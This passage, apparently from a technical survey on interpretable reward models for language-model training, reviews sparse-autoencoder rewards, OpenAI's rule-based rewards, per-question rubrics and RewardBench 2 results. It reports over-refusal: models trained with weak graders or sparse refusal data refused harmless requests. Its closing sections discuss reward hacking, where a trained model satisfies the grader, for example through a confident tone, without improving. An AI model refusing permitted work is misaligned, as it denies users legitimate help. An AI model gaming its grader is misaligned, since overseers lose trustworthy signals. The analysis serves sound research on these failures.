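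Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered accuracy from 73.6 to 68.4 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The learned features help, but most of the accuracy does not depend on them.

*SAFER* (2025) instead applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model, so its explanations are post-hoc. Features that separate good answers from bad ones can be misleading. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the high-reward reasoning texts were longer than the low-reward ones, so a feature that seems to detect good reasoning may detect only a longer or more complete solution.

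### Rules that a language model checks

The reward can also be built from a language model's answers to yes/no questions, like the text classifiers described earlier. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wrote true-or-false propositions about a chatbot's answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it is judgmental, or that it provides what the user asked for. A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability φ_i that each one is true. The total reward is

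total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ_i w_i φ_i

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. It acts as a side channel because the rules account for only part of the total reward, and the rest is not interpretable.

For each prompt, a written policy specifies whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with more care, as when a user mentions self-harm. Each case has its own set of about 20 features. To fit the weights, a program generated four answers of known rank for each of 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and a bad one. The fitting minimises the average of

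max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. This takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

OpenAI then trained chatbots with and without the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

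| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but their only advantage over human ratings was fewer needless refusals. The model trained on human ratings produced no unsafe content, so a developer most concerned about unsafe answers might prefer it.

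Its first version had refused every harmless request in the test set, because the human data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings. The researchers discovered this only after a full training run and some investigation. With written rules, a developer can check in advance whether the reward ranks a refusal below a helpful answer.

### A separate rubric for every question

General attributes such as correctness leave it to the grader to work out what a correct answer would contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead give every training question its own checklist. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge, also a language model, then checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

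reward = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3.

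Suppose one answer explains the formula perfectly and recommends giving all 780 units. It misses the safe dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the warning about overcorrection (0.9), so its reward is 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. Another answer gives only "about 150 units". It meets the criterion for the dose and, with a lenient judge, avoids the pitfall, so its reward is at most 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. The dangerous answer gets the higher reward, even though every term of the sum is easy to read.

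Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, which they call brittle. A judge that reads the whole answer can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. But developers can see only which criteria the judge received, not how much each one counted toward the score.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Compared with a model whose judge had no rubric, the version with overall scores did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, and up to 7% better on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

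A second experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, tested where the gain comes from. The score was 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it saw a reference answer. With rubrics, the score was 32.0% if the model that wrote them had no reference answers and 35.9% if it had them. Rubrics written by human experts gave 34.8%. The reference answers therefore matter about as much as the checklist format. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than using individual rubrics, which is a reason for caution about designs that apply the same few attributes to every question.

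Work on rubrics has grown quickly since then. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research that combines automatic checks for problems that have a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. It reports that the combination beat either reward alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on guidance from subject experts.

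### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*, where reward models must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category has questions with several equally good answers, where a reward model should not strongly prefer any one answer.

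The next table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those in *Skill-RM* (2026), a comparison from June 2026.

| Reward model | How it computes the reward | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 19 attributes, weights from the prompt | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Single score | 71.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder model, 4B | Weighted sum of features | 73.6 |
| Auto-Rubric, 32B | Language model with rubrics | 82.3 |
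| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Single score | 84.1 |

A model that outputs a single score has the best result in this table, but the readable designs are not far behind. Auto-Rubric, which is four times as large as Skywork-Reward-V2, scores slightly higher on another benchmark, JudgeBench (80.9 against 80.0). The models' training data also differ, so the table does not measure how much readability reduces accuracy. Rubrics don't guarantee accuracy, since another rubric-based system in the same comparison scored only 67.3.

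Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse training results. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87 across 113 models) with how well reward models picked the best of 16 existing answers. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. It mattered more whether the reward model had started from the same line of fine-tuned models as the language model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse at training a model from the Tulu 3 family, although both lines descend from the same Llama base model. A developer could therefore choose a readable reward that is a few points less accurate, perhaps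 without making the finished model worse.

### Satisfying the grader instead of the attribute

Reinforcement learning favors answers with high rewards, including answers that the grader overrates. Naming the attribute being scored does not prevent this. If a grader gives higher "correctness" scores to answers with a confident tone, training will produce confident answers, and the score will rise even if the answers are no more correct.

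In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, the smallest of four graders judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests because those graders applied the same written rules less accurately. Mu and colleagues suggest that refusing was the main behaviour those graders encouraged.

The rule-trained chatbot shows little sign of having learned to fool the largest grader. On a set of unsafe public prompts, the grader judged 96.0% of the chatbot's answers free of unsafe content, and Llama Guard 2, an independent safety classifier, judged 95.2% safe. For the chatbot trained on human ratings, and never against the grader, the figures were 99.8% and 98.8%. If the rule-trained chatbot had found weaknesses in the grader, the gap between the two judgments should have been wider for it than for the other chatbot,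 but it was slightly narrower (0.8 points versus 1.0). However, a subtler attribute such as honesty would leave much more room for error than apologies or refusals, which are easy to verify.

Wang, Dong and colleagues gave correctness the largest weight in the reward, yet reinforcement learning lowered their model's score from 0.60 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models resist common misconceptions. They suspect that the model drifted because few of the training prompts were multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. A different method, which trained on pairs of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, raised the score to 0.63. The score stayed there when that training continued with pairs ranked by the reward model, so the problem may lie in the reinforcement learning rather than in the correctness score.

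The evidence for rubrics is mixed. GPT-4o mini gave the rewards during Gunjal and colleagues' training and also graded the finished models on HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain could come from answers that suit this judge. The smaller gain on GPQA doesn't have this problem because GPQA's questions have fixed correct answers. Having doctors grade the HealthBench answers, or at least a judge not used in training, would show how much of the medical gain is real.
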